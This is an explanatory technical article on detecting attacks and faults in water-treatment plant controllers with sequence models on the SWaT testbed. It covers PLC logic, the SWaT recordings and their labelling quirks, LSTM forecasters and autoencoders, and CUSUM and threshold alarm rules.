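# Detecting controller-logic attacks and faults with sequence models on the SWaT water-treatment testbed

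## Controllers, their logic and the ways it can go wrong

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a stored program and sets actuators (the valves, pumps and motors that act on a physical process). In a water-treatment plant, PLCs control when tanks fill and pumps start. An attack on a controller, or a worn-out part, can make the water's flow or level differ from what the controller's commands should produce. The plant's ordinary alarms may not go off, because each reading still looks plausible on its own.

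Researchers train neural networks to detect such breaks in recordings of plant data. Many use recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working six-stage plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Most of the networks are sequence models, which take in a stretch of consecutive readings at once and so can learn that the water level should rise shortly after a valve opens.

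### One scan of the controller

PLCs date from the end of the 1960s, when General Motors wanted an electronic replacement for hard-wired relays. Engineers had to rewire a relay panel to change what it did, but they can change what a PLC does by loading a new program. This program, called the control logic, determines how the actuators respond to the sensor readings. Engineers often write it as a ladder diagram, which resembles a relay circuit drawn in rungs, or in structured text, which resembles the programming language Pascal.

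*HyPLC* (2019), a paper on translating controller programs so that their safety can be proved, uses the first stage of a water-treatment testbed as its running example. Raw water enters a tank through a valve, a sensor measures the level, and a pump sends the water to the next stage. In SWaT, the program opens the inlet valve when the level falls to a low mark and closes it when the level rises to a high one (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2021, *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*). In the *HyPLC* model, both marks sit inside the tank's safety limits, which leaves some margin while the valve moves.

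In an invented example, the valve opens when the water level falls to 500 mm and closes when it reaches 800 mm, and the tank is safe between 250 and 1,100 mm. The pump runs all the time and lowers the level by 0.5 mm a second, while an open valve adds 1 mm a second. In normal running, the level therefore alternates between rising for ten minutes and falling for ten minutes.

The controller manages this by repeating a fixed routine, the scan cycle. It first copies all the sensor values into memory. It then runs the program from the first line to the last using that copy, checking whether the level is at or below 500 and whether it is at or above 800. It stores the results in a second area of memory and passes them to the valve and the pump only after the program has finished. It then handles any network messages and begins again. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on the automated checking of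 ladder diagrams, gives 1 to 100 milliseconds as the typical cycle length. Even with a 100-millisecond cycle, the level in the example tank moves by only a twentieth of a millimetre between scans.

Because the controller copies its inputs once per scan, their values stay constant while the program runs, even if the water level changes in the meantime (*ESBMC-PLC+*, 2026). The commands therefore depend only on that snapshot and on what the program has kept in memory from earlier scans. Since the same snapshot and memory always produce the same commands, a model can learn the relation between them.

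Between the 500 mm and 800 mm marks, the valve stays where it was, so its correct position depends on earlier levels. A log entry showing the valve open at 650 mm is correct if the tank is filling from 500 mm, but wrong if the level reached 800 mm a few minutes ago and has been falling since, because the valve should then be shut. The two cases can't be told apart from that entry alone, which is the basic argument for using sequence models here.

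### The operator's screen and the historian

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the sensor, controller and actuator as a control loop, with people and record-keeping connected from outside. Operators use a human-machine interface, in practice a screen, to see the state of the process and change set points such as the 500 and 800 mm marks. The historian is the server that logs all sensor and actuator values. In SWaT it logs them once a second, so each row covers between ten and a thousand controller scans if the controller keeps to typical cycle times. This loses very little information about a tank whose level changes slowly, but the log can miss a command that lasts a fraction of a second.

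The sensors in SWaT connect to the PLCs, and the screen and the historian get their readings through the PLCs. If a value in a PLC is wrong, the value on the screen and in the historian will usually be wrong too.

Conventional alarms check one value against one limit. An alarm set at 1,100 mm will detect a tank that is about to overflow, but it doesn't check whether the valve should be open or whether the level is responding to the valve.

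### Three different faults under one name

*Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) defines anomalies as violations of the expected cause and effect among sensors, actuators and control logic, whether caused by attacks, faulty actuators or process disturbances. This broad sense of "logic-layer anomaly" is the most useful one for a plant operator, who wants to know about any such violation, whatever its cause. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, "controller logic attacks", more narrowly, for changes to a PLC's program or to its firmware, the built-in software that runs the program. It assumes that the sensor readings are true, so good results don't show whether the method can detect false readings.

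**The stored program has changed.** Suppose the program now closes the valve at 650 mm instead of 800. The level moves between 500 and 650, as it has thousands of times before, and the valve is still either open or shut. Only the pattern is new. The valve opens every ten minutes instead of every twenty, so it wears out sooner. Chen and colleagues describe a more drastic example, in which the altered program keeps the inlet valve shut permanently and the tank runs dry. Even then, the level in the example tank would take more than eight minutes to fall from 500 mm to the safety limit, and every reading on the way down would be acceptable.

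A changed program may also behave normally for a while. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on monitoring behaviour cannot detect a code change that doesn't affect behaviour. Comparing program files with a clean copy can miss tampering too, because, as Zhou and colleagues note, altered firmware can change the outputs while the program code looks untouched.

**The program is intact, but its inputs are false or something overrides its commands.** If the level reading freezes at 600 mm while the tank is filling, the program works as designed and keeps the valve open because the reading is still below 800 mm. A reading of 600 mm and an open valve are each normal, but it is abnormal for the level to stay constant for ten minutes while the valve is open. The real level passes the safety limit after about 17 minutes. With an override, the reading is true and the program orders the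 valve to close at 800 mm, but the valve stays open because another command overrides the program's. The level then takes ten minutes to climb from 800 to 1,100 mm, and no limit alarm sounds until it gets there.

**Equipment has failed.** The level drops to 500 mm, the program commands the valve to open, and the valve's motor turns and signals "open". But the disc inside has come loose, and no water enters. For the next eight minutes, the log shows the valve open and the level within the safe range, but falling when it should be rising.

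All of these examples involve two relations. The program determines how commands depend on readings, and physics determines how later readings depend on commands, as when opening a valve raises the level. A changed program breaks the first relation and leaves the second intact. A frozen reading or a loose valve disc breaks the second, while the program's commands still follow its rules. In the historian's data, an override looks much like a changed program, since the valve is open when it should be shut under the rules.

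A detector working from recordings can therefore often identify which relation has failed, but much less often the cause. A sensor frozen by an attacker and one that froze by itself can leave identical logs. If an operator lowers the upper set point to 650 mm for a legitimate reason, the log also matches the first example above exactly.

### Attacks on real controllers

PLC security drew little attention before June 2010, when researchers uncovered Stuxnet. This computer worm changed the code of controllers in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme and reportedly made centrifuges break apart. While it issued abnormal commands, it showed the operators a loop of normal values.

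Water utilities are now among the targets of similar interference. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies in April and updated in July, covers attacks on water and wastewater systems, energy and local government. At one victim, whose sector the agencies do not name, the attackers had loaded a program that kept the existing logic for downstream equipment but added instructions overriding those that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found false data on operators' screens and changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition with no warning to staff. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

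Part of a plant's alarm system may run inside the controller program that an attacker changes, which is a reason to run a separate detector elsewhere. But that detector needs true data. If the false values that reach the screen also reach the historian, the detector can only look for inconsistencies between them, and an attacker who replays a complete and consistent stretch of normal operation leaves few.

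### Learning from normal operation or from attacks

In principle, an engineer could read the control logic and write down all the relations that ought to hold, but outsiders often can't get the program. Zhou and colleagues report from their dealings with several state-owned operators that regulations class the code as confidential, and that some of it belongs to suppliers who withhold it even from the operators. But these operators will usually let a security contractor record a PLC's inputs and outputs. Researchers therefore learn the relations from data instead, in two main ways.

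In normal-only learning, the model trains on a period without attacks. A common version predicts upcoming values from recent ones. In the example tank, if the level reads 600 mm and the valve is open, such a model would predict about 630 mm a minute later. If the sensor has frozen, the recorded value is still 600 mm, so the prediction error is 30 mm. The detector raises an alarm when a score based on such errors passes a threshold. This approach requires no examples of attacks and can detect ones that nobody has thought of. It can also raise an alarm after a new set point or a pump replacement, because the model has learned usual behaviour, which can differ from correct behaviour.

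In supervised learning, a model learns to tell normal from anomalous behavior using a recording in which every second is labeled as one or the other. Anomalous examples are hard to get. In earlier work, Chen and colleagues inserted random faults into PLC programs, recorded the resulting sensor traces, and trained a classifier to separate them from traces produced by the original programs. This worked well in a simulator but looked impractical for a real plant, because many of the faults had no physical effect and few plant owners would agree to run deliberately broken programs. Attacks staged on a testbed also provide labeled examples, but a model trained on them may learn the peculiarities of those attacks and miss others.

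Researchers judge both sorts of detector by the same measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the anomalous material that the detector catches. With TP for true positives (anomalous seconds flagged), FP for false positives (normal seconds flagged) and FN for false negatives (anomalous seconds missed):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

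F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, an average that stays close to the lower one.

For example, an attack might be under way for 400 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour-long recording. If a detector flags 300 seconds, 240 during the attack and 60 outside it, its precision is 240/300, or 0.80, its recall is 240/400, or 0.60, and its F1 is about 0.69. Its accuracy, the share of all seconds it classifies correctly, is 94%. But a detector that never raised an alarm would still be 89% accurate, with a recall of zero, because most of the hour is normal. F1 avoids this problem because its calculation leaves out normal seconds that were correctly not flagged.

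Supervised detectors tend to have higher published F1 scores on SWaT. In a comparison that Joshi and colleagues compiled, three detectors trained without attack labels score about 0.80, 0.81 and 0.88, while a supervised combination of several classifiers with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network that carries a gated memory from one time step to the next) scores about 0.97. This gap is weak evidence of how well either approach would detect an unfamiliar attack, because when a supervised model is trained and tested on parts of the same recording, the same attacks can appear in both parts, an advantage that a model trained only on normal operation doesn't have.

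## What the SWaT recordings contain and leave out

SWaT has operated since March 2015 at iTrust, the cyber-security research centre of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant treats about 19 litres of water a minute, according to iTrust's page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Researchers may upload their own code to its controllers, which few public plants would allow. But the recordings that most studies use date from December 2015 and contain no attack that changed a controller's program.

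### Six stages and 51 columns

Each of the six stages has its own PLC. Stage 1 holds raw water in a tank, and stage 2 adds chemicals to disinfect it and adjust its acidity. In stage 3, the water passes through ultrafiltration membranes, which hold back particles larger than 0.1 micrometres. Ultraviolet lamps in stage 4 destroy the leftover chlorine, which would otherwise damage the reverse-osmosis membranes in stage 5. Stage 6 stores the purified water and flushes the stage 3 membranes clean with the water that reverse osmosis rejects, a step called backwash.

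Each device's name consists of letters for its type and a number whose first digit is its stage. LIT101 is the level sensor on the raw-water tank, MV101 is the motorised valve that fills it, and P101 is the pump that empties it.

The stages depend on one another. Chen and colleagues reproduce part of the stage 1 program, which starts pump P101 when valve MV201 is open and the level in the stage 3 tank, LIT301, is at its low mark, and stops the pump when LIT301 reaches its high mark. A false level reading in stage 3 can therefore make a pump in stage 1 run at the wrong time, and a detector that uses only stage 1 data cannot identify the cause.

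The testbed team's paper, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017), describes the 2015 recording. The recording has 51 columns, one for each of 25 sensors and 26 actuators. (The paper lists LIT401, a level sensor, among the actuators.) Chen and colleagues count 36 sensors and 30 actuators in the whole plant, and 1,747 input variables across the six controllers' programs, so a detector trained on the recording has only a small part of the data those programs use.

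The recording also has only one column per actuator, which holds the actuator's state. It omits the controller's commands, so an override and a changed program look very similar in the log.

Some columns carry almost no information. Eight of the 26 actuators are backup pumps, such as P102, which should stay off unless P101 fails. The team did not use P601 during the recording, and P603 did not yet exist in the plant. A network trained on normal operation can learn little about such columns except that they stay constant.

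### Eleven days in December 2015

The team emptied the tanks and began recording on the afternoon of 22 December. The plant then ran continuously for 11 days while the historian logged every column. The team also captured network traffic, but most sequence-model work uses only the historian's data.

*Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) reports 496,800 normal records and 449,919 from the attack period. At one record a second, that is 138 hours (5.75 days) of normal operation and 125 hours (about 5.2 days) of the attack period. Papers usually describe the same 11 days as seven normal days followed by four days with attacks. By the record counts, the normal data available for training a detector cover less than a week, with one set of equipment and no change of season.

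The normal data exist in two versions, which explains why some papers give a training set of 496,800 records and others one of 495,000. The first version starts while staff are still draining a tank, so LIT101 changes for 30 minutes with no recorded flow in or out. The second version leaves out those 1,800 seconds, according to iTrust's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. A network trained on the first version therefore has "normal" examples of a level changing without flow, which is the kind of inconsistency it should later detect.

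Both versions still contain the start-up. Goh and colleagues report that the stage 1 tank took about five hours to fill from empty and the tanks in stages 3 and 4 took about six. This filling is correct behaviour, but it happens only once and looks very different from the cycles that follow. Kravchik and Shabtai cut the first 16,000 records, about four and a half hours, which removes most of the start-up.

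Every second of the attack period is labelled. Alikhani (2026), in *DKD-KAN*, counts 395,298 seconds labelled normal and 54,621 labelled attack, or 12.14%. The normal seconds are used to test for false alarms, so it matters whether they resemble the normal seconds used in training. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compares the training and attack periods by measuring the area between each column's two cumulative distribution curves, which is zero if the distributions are identical. It reports a close match for LIT101, a slight offset for the water-hardness sensor AIT401, and large differences for many other columns. The attacks must cause some of this difference, since they fill about an eighth of the attack period. Any remaining difference is a likely source of false alarms.

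### How the team attacked its own plant

In general terms, the team carried out the attacks by intercepting messages on the network that connects the PLCs to the supervisory computers and altering the values in them. Some of these values were sensor readings and others were commands to pumps and valves, as Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) explain in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*. The attacks left the controllers' stored programs unchanged, and Goh and colleagues list unchanged PLC firmware among their assumptions.

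The team planned each attack to cause a particular harm, such as an overflowing tank, a pump running dry, a burst pipe or wasted chemicals. Attack 21, on the evening of 29 December, was meant to overflow the raw-water tank. The level reading from LIT101 stayed at 700 mm for 12 minutes while the inlet valve was open. The historian logged this false reading, so the recording doesn't contain the true level for those minutes.

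iTrust counts 41 attacks and most papers count 36. Inoue and colleagues explain the gap: attacks 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18 had no effect on the physical state of the plant. The numbering still runs to 41, which is why papers that test on 36 attacks refer to an "attack 41".

Goh and colleagues divide the 36 by how many points an attack altered, a point being a sensor or actuator, and over how many stages:

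| Type of attack | Number |
|---|---|
| One stage, one point | 26 |
| One stage, several points | 4 |
| Several stages, single point | 2 |
| Several stages, several points | 4 |

The boundaries between the four attack types are unclear. The paper's definition of the two "multi-stage single-point" attacks is hard to tell apart from its definition of the multi-point ones. Inoue and colleagues briefly describe every attack, and 13 of their descriptions name more than one altered device, whereas the official division suggests ten. One reason for the mismatch is that Goh and colleagues call attack 21 single-point, although by their own account it involved both a false level and a pump. Scores broken down by type therefore need some caution, also because three of the types contain very few attacks.

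Zhou and colleagues, whose SRLR method recovers control rules from data, sort the same 36 attacks by the kind of value altered. They count 19 attacks on actuator values, 6 on sensor values that keep a consistent relation to some actuator, and 11 on other sensor values. These categories relate more closely to control logic, but the match is imprecise.

The first group is mixed. In Inoue and colleagues' descriptions, 19 of the 36 attacks alter at least one actuator, and 8 of those also falsify a sensor reading. The other 11 are the only attacks that leave every sensor reading true. The division between the other two groups depends as much on what the method could recover as on what the controllers do. Zhou and colleagues describe the last group as sensor values not directly related to the control logic and give LIT301 as their example. Yet the program that Chen and colleagues reproduce uses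 LIT301 to switch pump P101 on and off.

### What kinds of failure the attacks represent

All 36 attacks feed a controller false inputs, override its commands, or both, while leaving its program intact. Some fit the detection problem well, such as attack 21, in which each value was ordinary on its own.

Other attacks are much cruder. Zhou and colleagues found that LIT301 stays between 780 and 1,020 mm in the training data. Attack 7 raised its reading to 1,100 mm, which a conventional limit alarm would catch. A detector's overall score on SWaT covers both kinds of attack, so a good score doesn't by itself show that the detector has learned the control logic.

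The attacks also leave out careful forgery of sensor readings. The altered readings in the published list are either held at a fixed value or moved steadily up or down, and none of the descriptions mentions a replay of normal operation across many sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that their results are limited because the attacks were relatively simple and falsified only a few values at a time.

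The SWaT recordings include no changed controller programs. The nearest substitutes are the 11 attacks that alter only actuators, but most SWaT attacks end within half an hour, whereas a rewritten rule would apply every time its conditions were met, perhaps for weeks. Nothing in the 2015 recording resembles the new, regular cycle that a lowered set point would produce.

Chen and colleagues treated altered code as a separate problem and had to make their own test for it. They trained networks to predict a controller's commands from its inputs, using offline copies of the SWaT programs, and then made 120 code changes that affected behaviour. The networks detected all of them. This is good evidence that someone with the original program and access to the controllers' inputs can detect such changes, but much weaker evidence that a detector with only the historian's 51 columns can.

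The recordings also contain no documented natural equipment faults. Goh and colleagues state that the normal period ran without attacks or faults, and every anomaly in the later period is deliberate. A few attacks do resemble faults. Two stop the backwash drain valve MV303 from opening, as a jam might, and two set the flow reading FIT401 to zero, as a dead sensor might. A detector that catches these attacks may also catch the corresponding breakdowns if they are equally sudden.

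In attack 41, the slowest drift on the list, the LIT301 reading falls by half a millimetre a second. *DAICS* (2020), a paper on a deep-learning detector, describes a drift at that rate lasting seven minutes, which would move the reading by 210 mm. A sensor going out of calibration through wear could take months to move that far, and would meanwhile affect the data that a detector treats as normal. Inoue and colleagues warn that results on injected attacks may not carry over to other anomalies, and Kravchik and Shabtai leave faulty equipment to future work.

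### Labels that follow the clock

The team logged when each attack started and ended, and used the log to label the data by hand. The labels are therefore a reliable record of the attackers' actions, but often a poor guide to the state of the water.

The labels differ most clearly from the plant's behaviour after an attack ends. After attack 21, the level in the raw-water tank took nearly two hours to return to its usual cycle, and that whole period is labelled normal. Kravchik and Shabtai show the same for attack 30, in which a false level reading and a continuously running pump were meant to empty the tank. They argue that a detector is right to raise an alarm during the recovery because the plant is not behaving normally, although second-by-second scoring counts this as a false alarm.

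The opposite error occurs at the start of some attacks. Goh and colleagues note that some take time to have an effect, so the first seconds of these attacks are labeled as an attack while the plant still looks normal.

The schedule makes this worse because the team did not always let the plant settle between attacks. An appendix to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) lists the times of individual attacks. On the first morning, six of the 36 attacks took place within 106 minutes, some only four to seven minutes apart. A detector that raises an alarm in one of those gaps may be responding to the previous attack. If the alarm comes just after the next attack starts, the detector may be credited with detecting the new attack when it was responding to the previous one.

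Kravchik and Shabtai list four attacks, numbers 4, 13, 14 and 29, that failed to have their expected impact, and a fifth, number 24, that fell short of it. A mechanical interlock, a safety device that physically prevents an unsafe action, blocked attack 29. Attack 4 targeted the valve MV504, which is not among the 51 recorded devices, so the log could show the attack only through side effects, and none occurred. These attacks still count as misses if a detector raises no alarm, so when a detector finds 32 of 36 attacks, the remaining four may not be detectable.

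The recordings also contain some noise unrelated to attacks. Zhou and colleagues found moments in the attack period when the inlet valve MV101 and the flow sensor next to it, FIT101, were out of step because one of the values updated late. These mismatches caused false alarms even though their rule linking the two was correct.

Attack lengths vary widely. Kravchik and Shabtai report that the shortest lasted 100 seconds, the second longest 1,689 and the longest 35,899. The longest was attack 28, which shut down pump P302 in the early hours of 31 December. Goh and colleagues, however, write that attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour.

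Attack 28 lasted 34,208 seconds, or about nine and a half hours, according to the times that Koistinen and colleagues list, rather than 35,899 seconds. The larger figure probably covers attacks 27 and 28 together, since attack 28 began one second after attack 27 ended and the two span exactly 35,899 seconds. Attack 11 likewise began at the moment attack 10 ended. A program that counts unbroken runs of attack labels will therefore find fewer than 36 attacks, so papers that report slightly different numbers of attacks may have used the same data.

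By either figure, this one episode makes up more than 60% of the seconds labelled as attack, so it has a large effect on any score counted by seconds.

### The later recordings

iTrust has released more data since, but Alikhani still describes the 2015 version as the one researchers study most. The list of releases suggests why:

| Release | Contents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 136 hours over six days | None |
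| July 2019 | Three normal hours and one with attacks | 6 |
| December 2019 | Three normal hours and one with attacks | 6, using malware |
| June 2020 | Four runs of two or four hours, network traffic only | None |
| December 2023 | 105 hours, together with the water-distribution testbed WADI | None |

An hour of data with six attacks is too little for comparing detectors, because a single chance detection changes the detection rate by 17 percentage points. The December 2019 attacks do differ in kind, since they began with malware on the engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the controllers, and included both theft of historian data and disruption of the process.

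With the long attack-free recordings, researchers can test whether a detector's model of normal operation stays valid over time, which they can't do with the 2015 data alone. Koistinen and colleagues trained a model on the 2015 data and ran it on the 2017 recording, in which every alarm is false. The false-alarm rate rose sharply, and the same few sensors, among them the conductivity sensor AIT201, repeatedly set off alarms. The readings had evidently shifted between the two recordings, though they did not examine the signals in detail.

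A separate series of recordings comes from exercises in which outside teams attack the plant live. iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* lists three days of data from 2017, 136,805 rows from August 2019, and 18 files from 2020, each covering about four hours. Because the attackers do not run the testbed, their attacks are less likely to follow one team's habits. The 2020 files also state whether each attack succeeded, unlike the labels in the 2015 data.

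None of these releases includes a labelled set of natural breakdowns. During the 2023 recording, one of WADI's consumer tanks had a faulty sensor, but the staff set the flow to that tank to zero for the whole run to keep the sensor from triggering. iTrust published the result as a clean dataset.

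## Training a recurrent forecaster on normal operation and setting its alarm

In the most common design, a network trains on SWaT's attack-free week until it can predict every column one second ahead. A separate rule then raises an alarm when the prediction errors are large enough. Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 preprint describes the procedure from the raw log to the alarm.

### From the log to training examples

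After cutting the start-up period, they had 480,800 seconds of normal operation. They trained on 80% of it and kept 20% to check the network's progress. They scaled every column to run from 0 to 1, using its smallest and largest training values:

scaled value = (value − training minimum) / (training maximum − training minimum)

In the example tank, whose valve opens at 500 mm and closes at 800, a level of 650 mm becomes 0.5. A level of 1,100 mm during an attack becomes 2.0, far outside the usual range. If researchers scaled the attack period by its own extremes instead, the same level could become 1.0 and look ordinary.

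A column that never changes has a range of zero, so it can't be scaled by dividing by its range. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) drop seven such columns before comparing eleven detectors in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. The log stores pump and valve states as codes. Kravchik and Shabtai scale these codes the same way as water levels, which imposes an order that may be meaningless. *Deep anomaly detection for industrial systems* instead uses embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that the network learns for each state.

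Kravchik and Shabtai also add the difference between each column's current value and an earlier one. This gives the network how fast the tank is filling as well as its level.

Many later papers downsample the data before training. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, kept one reading every five seconds. This shortens training and makes it harder for the network to memorise noise, but it can drop commands that last only two or three seconds. They also removed columns whose values were distributed very differently in the training and attack periods, which requires data from the attack period.

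The next step is to cut the log into windows, which are stretches of consecutive seconds. With a window of 200 seconds, the network reads seconds 1 to 200 and predicts second 201, then reads seconds 2 to 201 and predicts second 202. The 384,640 training seconds give 384,440 examples. Kravchik and Shabtai tried windows between 50 and 1,000 seconds long. At first they had the network predict the following 200 seconds at once, but predicting a single second worked better.

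Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (recorded value − predicted value)² over all columns and examples. It ends when the error on the reserved 20% stops falling, or after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), whichever comes first. Every type of network tested reached a typical error of about 0.02 or less once it was large enough.

An error of 0.02 would be 6 mm in the example tank, whereas repeating the last reading would be wrong by only 0.5 mm. The average error covers all columns, and a pump that switches on a second earlier or later than predicted adds far more to it than a slowly changing level does. A low average is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned how the valve affects the tank.

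### Inside the LSTM

Training a recurrent network involves passing corrections back from an error to the steps that led to it. In earlier networks, these corrections tended to shrink to nothing or grow out of control over many steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to solve this problem. Its memory changes mainly by addition, so corrections can travel back much further.

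In the form now standard, the network combines the current readings xₜ with its own previous output hₜ₋₁ and its previous memory cₜ₋₁:

fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Training sets the weights W, U and b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

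The forget gate fₜ sets how much of each memory entry to keep, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The candidate gₜ is new content for the memory, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of it to write. The output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory to pass on. A final layer turns the last output hₜ into the forecast, ŷₜ₊₁ = Vhₜ + b₅, with one number per column.

For the example tank, a single memory entry could store which of the two marks the level last touched. When the level reaches 500, the forget gate closes, the input gate opens and the entry becomes 1, for "filling". It stays at 1 until the level reaches 800, when the network overwrites it with −1. To hold the value until then, the forget gate must stay very close to 1. At 0.99, the entry would lose more than 99% of its value over the ten minutes of filling, while at 0.999 it would keep about 55%.

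Real networks rarely separate these functions so clearly, and the window also limits what the memory can contain. In a typical setup, the memory is empty at the start of each window, and a 200-second window often begins after the level last reached either mark. The network must then infer from the valve's state and the rising level that the tank is filling.

### Forecasting the next value or rebuilding the window

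A one-second forecast can miss the kind of fault that sequence models are meant to detect. If the level sensor freezes at 600 mm while the valve is open, the network predicts 600.5 mm and the log records 600. That error is less than 0.2% of the range, whereas a forecast one minute ahead would be wrong by 30 mm. The network also takes the false readings from the log as inputs. After a few minutes, its input window contains only a flat line, and it may well predict that the level will stay at 600 mm.

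In their 2019 follow-up, Kravchik and Shabtai found that networks modelling one column at a time mostly followed recent values and were useful mainly for detecting abrupt changes. Predicting further ahead detected more attacks but also raised more false alarms. Modelling all the columns of one controller together, or those of several related controllers, worked better because the network could compare the tank level with the valve state.

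In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) applied TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on time series from many fields, to SWaT with no further training. It forecast each column separately, predicting 32 readings from the previous 100. The error jumped when an anomaly began and when it ended, but fell almost to zero once the whole window lay inside the anomaly, because the model accurately continued whatever pattern it was given. F1 was close to zero even though they chose the threshold that gave the best score on the test data.

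Unlike a forecaster, an autoencoder compresses a window into a shorter code and rebuilds the same window from it, so its error measures how badly the window fits the patterns of normal operation. In an LSTM autoencoder, one LSTM reads the window and passes only its final state to a second LSTM, which rebuilds the readings. Ozbek and colleagues use this design with windows of 30 readings. The same pair of networks can forecast if the second one learns to produce the following seconds, which is how Kravchik and Shabtai used them in 2018.

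Suppose an autoencoder is trained only on data in which the level rises 30 mm a minute whenever the valve is open. If the valve is then open for a minute while the level stays at 600 mm, the autoencoder might reconstruct the level as a line rising from 585 to 615 mm. The error would reach 15 mm at both ends of the window, compared with 0.5 mm for the one-second forecast.

This only works if the autoencoder can't copy its input. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) notes that even a linear model could in theory learn to do so, and would then reconstruct an attack perfectly. The short code is meant to prevent this. In 2019 Kravchik and Shabtai tried several kinds of autoencoder, including LSTM-based ones, and got the best results from the simplest, whose code was half the size of its input. Its F1 on SWaT, counted by seconds, was 0.844, against 0.871 for their earlier convolutional forecaster.

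### Adding up small errors

The network produces one error per column every second, and the alarm rule uses these errors to decide whether to raise an alarm. The testbed's own researchers built the first widely cited recurrent detector for SWaT. In *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) combined a recurrent forecaster with the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method statisticians devised in the 1950s to detect changes in a series of measurements.

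CUSUM keeps two running totals for each column. With xₜ for the recorded value minus the predicted one, and ω for a small allowance, the standard form is:

SHₜ = max(0, SHₜ₋₁ + xₜ − ω)

SLₜ = min(0, SLₜ₋₁ + xₜ + ω)

Both totals start at zero. The detector raises an alarm when SH rises above an upper limit or SL falls below a lower one. Random errors mostly cancel out, and the allowance pulls both totals back towards zero, but errors that keep the same sign add up.

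Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster keeps predicting a rising level and the frozen sensor therefore gives an error of −0.5 mm every second. If the allowance is 0.2 mm and the lower limit is −30 mm, SL falls by 0.3 mm a second and passes the limit after about 100 seconds, although no single error exceeds 0.5 mm. Because each column has its own totals, the rule also helps indicate which sensor the attackers falsified, which Goh and colleagues stress.

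Goh and colleagues tested the method only on the first of the six stages. Kravchik and Shabtai report that it found nine of ten attacks and raised four false alarms. With only ten attacks, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate from 90% to 80%. Stage 1 is also the easiest place to start, since no earlier stage can disturb it. Each column needs its own limits, which Goh and colleagues set by experiment.

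### Waiting for a large error to last

Kravchik and Shabtai tried CUSUM too, but got better results from a rule with only two settings for all columns together. They first take the size of each error, e = |recorded − predicted|. Some columns are much harder to predict than others, so they compare e with that column's usual error, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread):

z = |e − μ| / σ

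The detector then takes the largest z among all columns. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold T for at least W seconds.

The table below shows the rule applied to invented numbers for two columns, with T = 2 and W = 3. The level has μ = 0.3 mm and σ = 0.2 mm, and the flow has μ = 0.01 m³/h and σ = 0.01 m³/h.

| Second | Level error | Level z | Flow error | Flow z | Largest z | Seconds in a row above T |
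|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3: alarm |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In second 2, a pump starts slightly earlier than the network predicted, and the flow error is eight standard deviations above its mean. This error lasts only one second, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. The level error from second 4 onwards is much less extreme, but it persists and triggers the alarm in second 6.

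The rule includes a waiting time, W, because it removes most of the false alarms caused by pumps switching. It also delays every true alarm by at least W seconds. Kravchik and Shabtai tried values of W from 50 to 300 seconds. The shortest SWaT attack lasts 100 seconds, so if W is longer than that, the detector can catch the attack only through its after-effects. The count also resets if the error drops below T for even one second, and an error that stays just under T never triggers an alarm, although CUSUM would eventually catch it.

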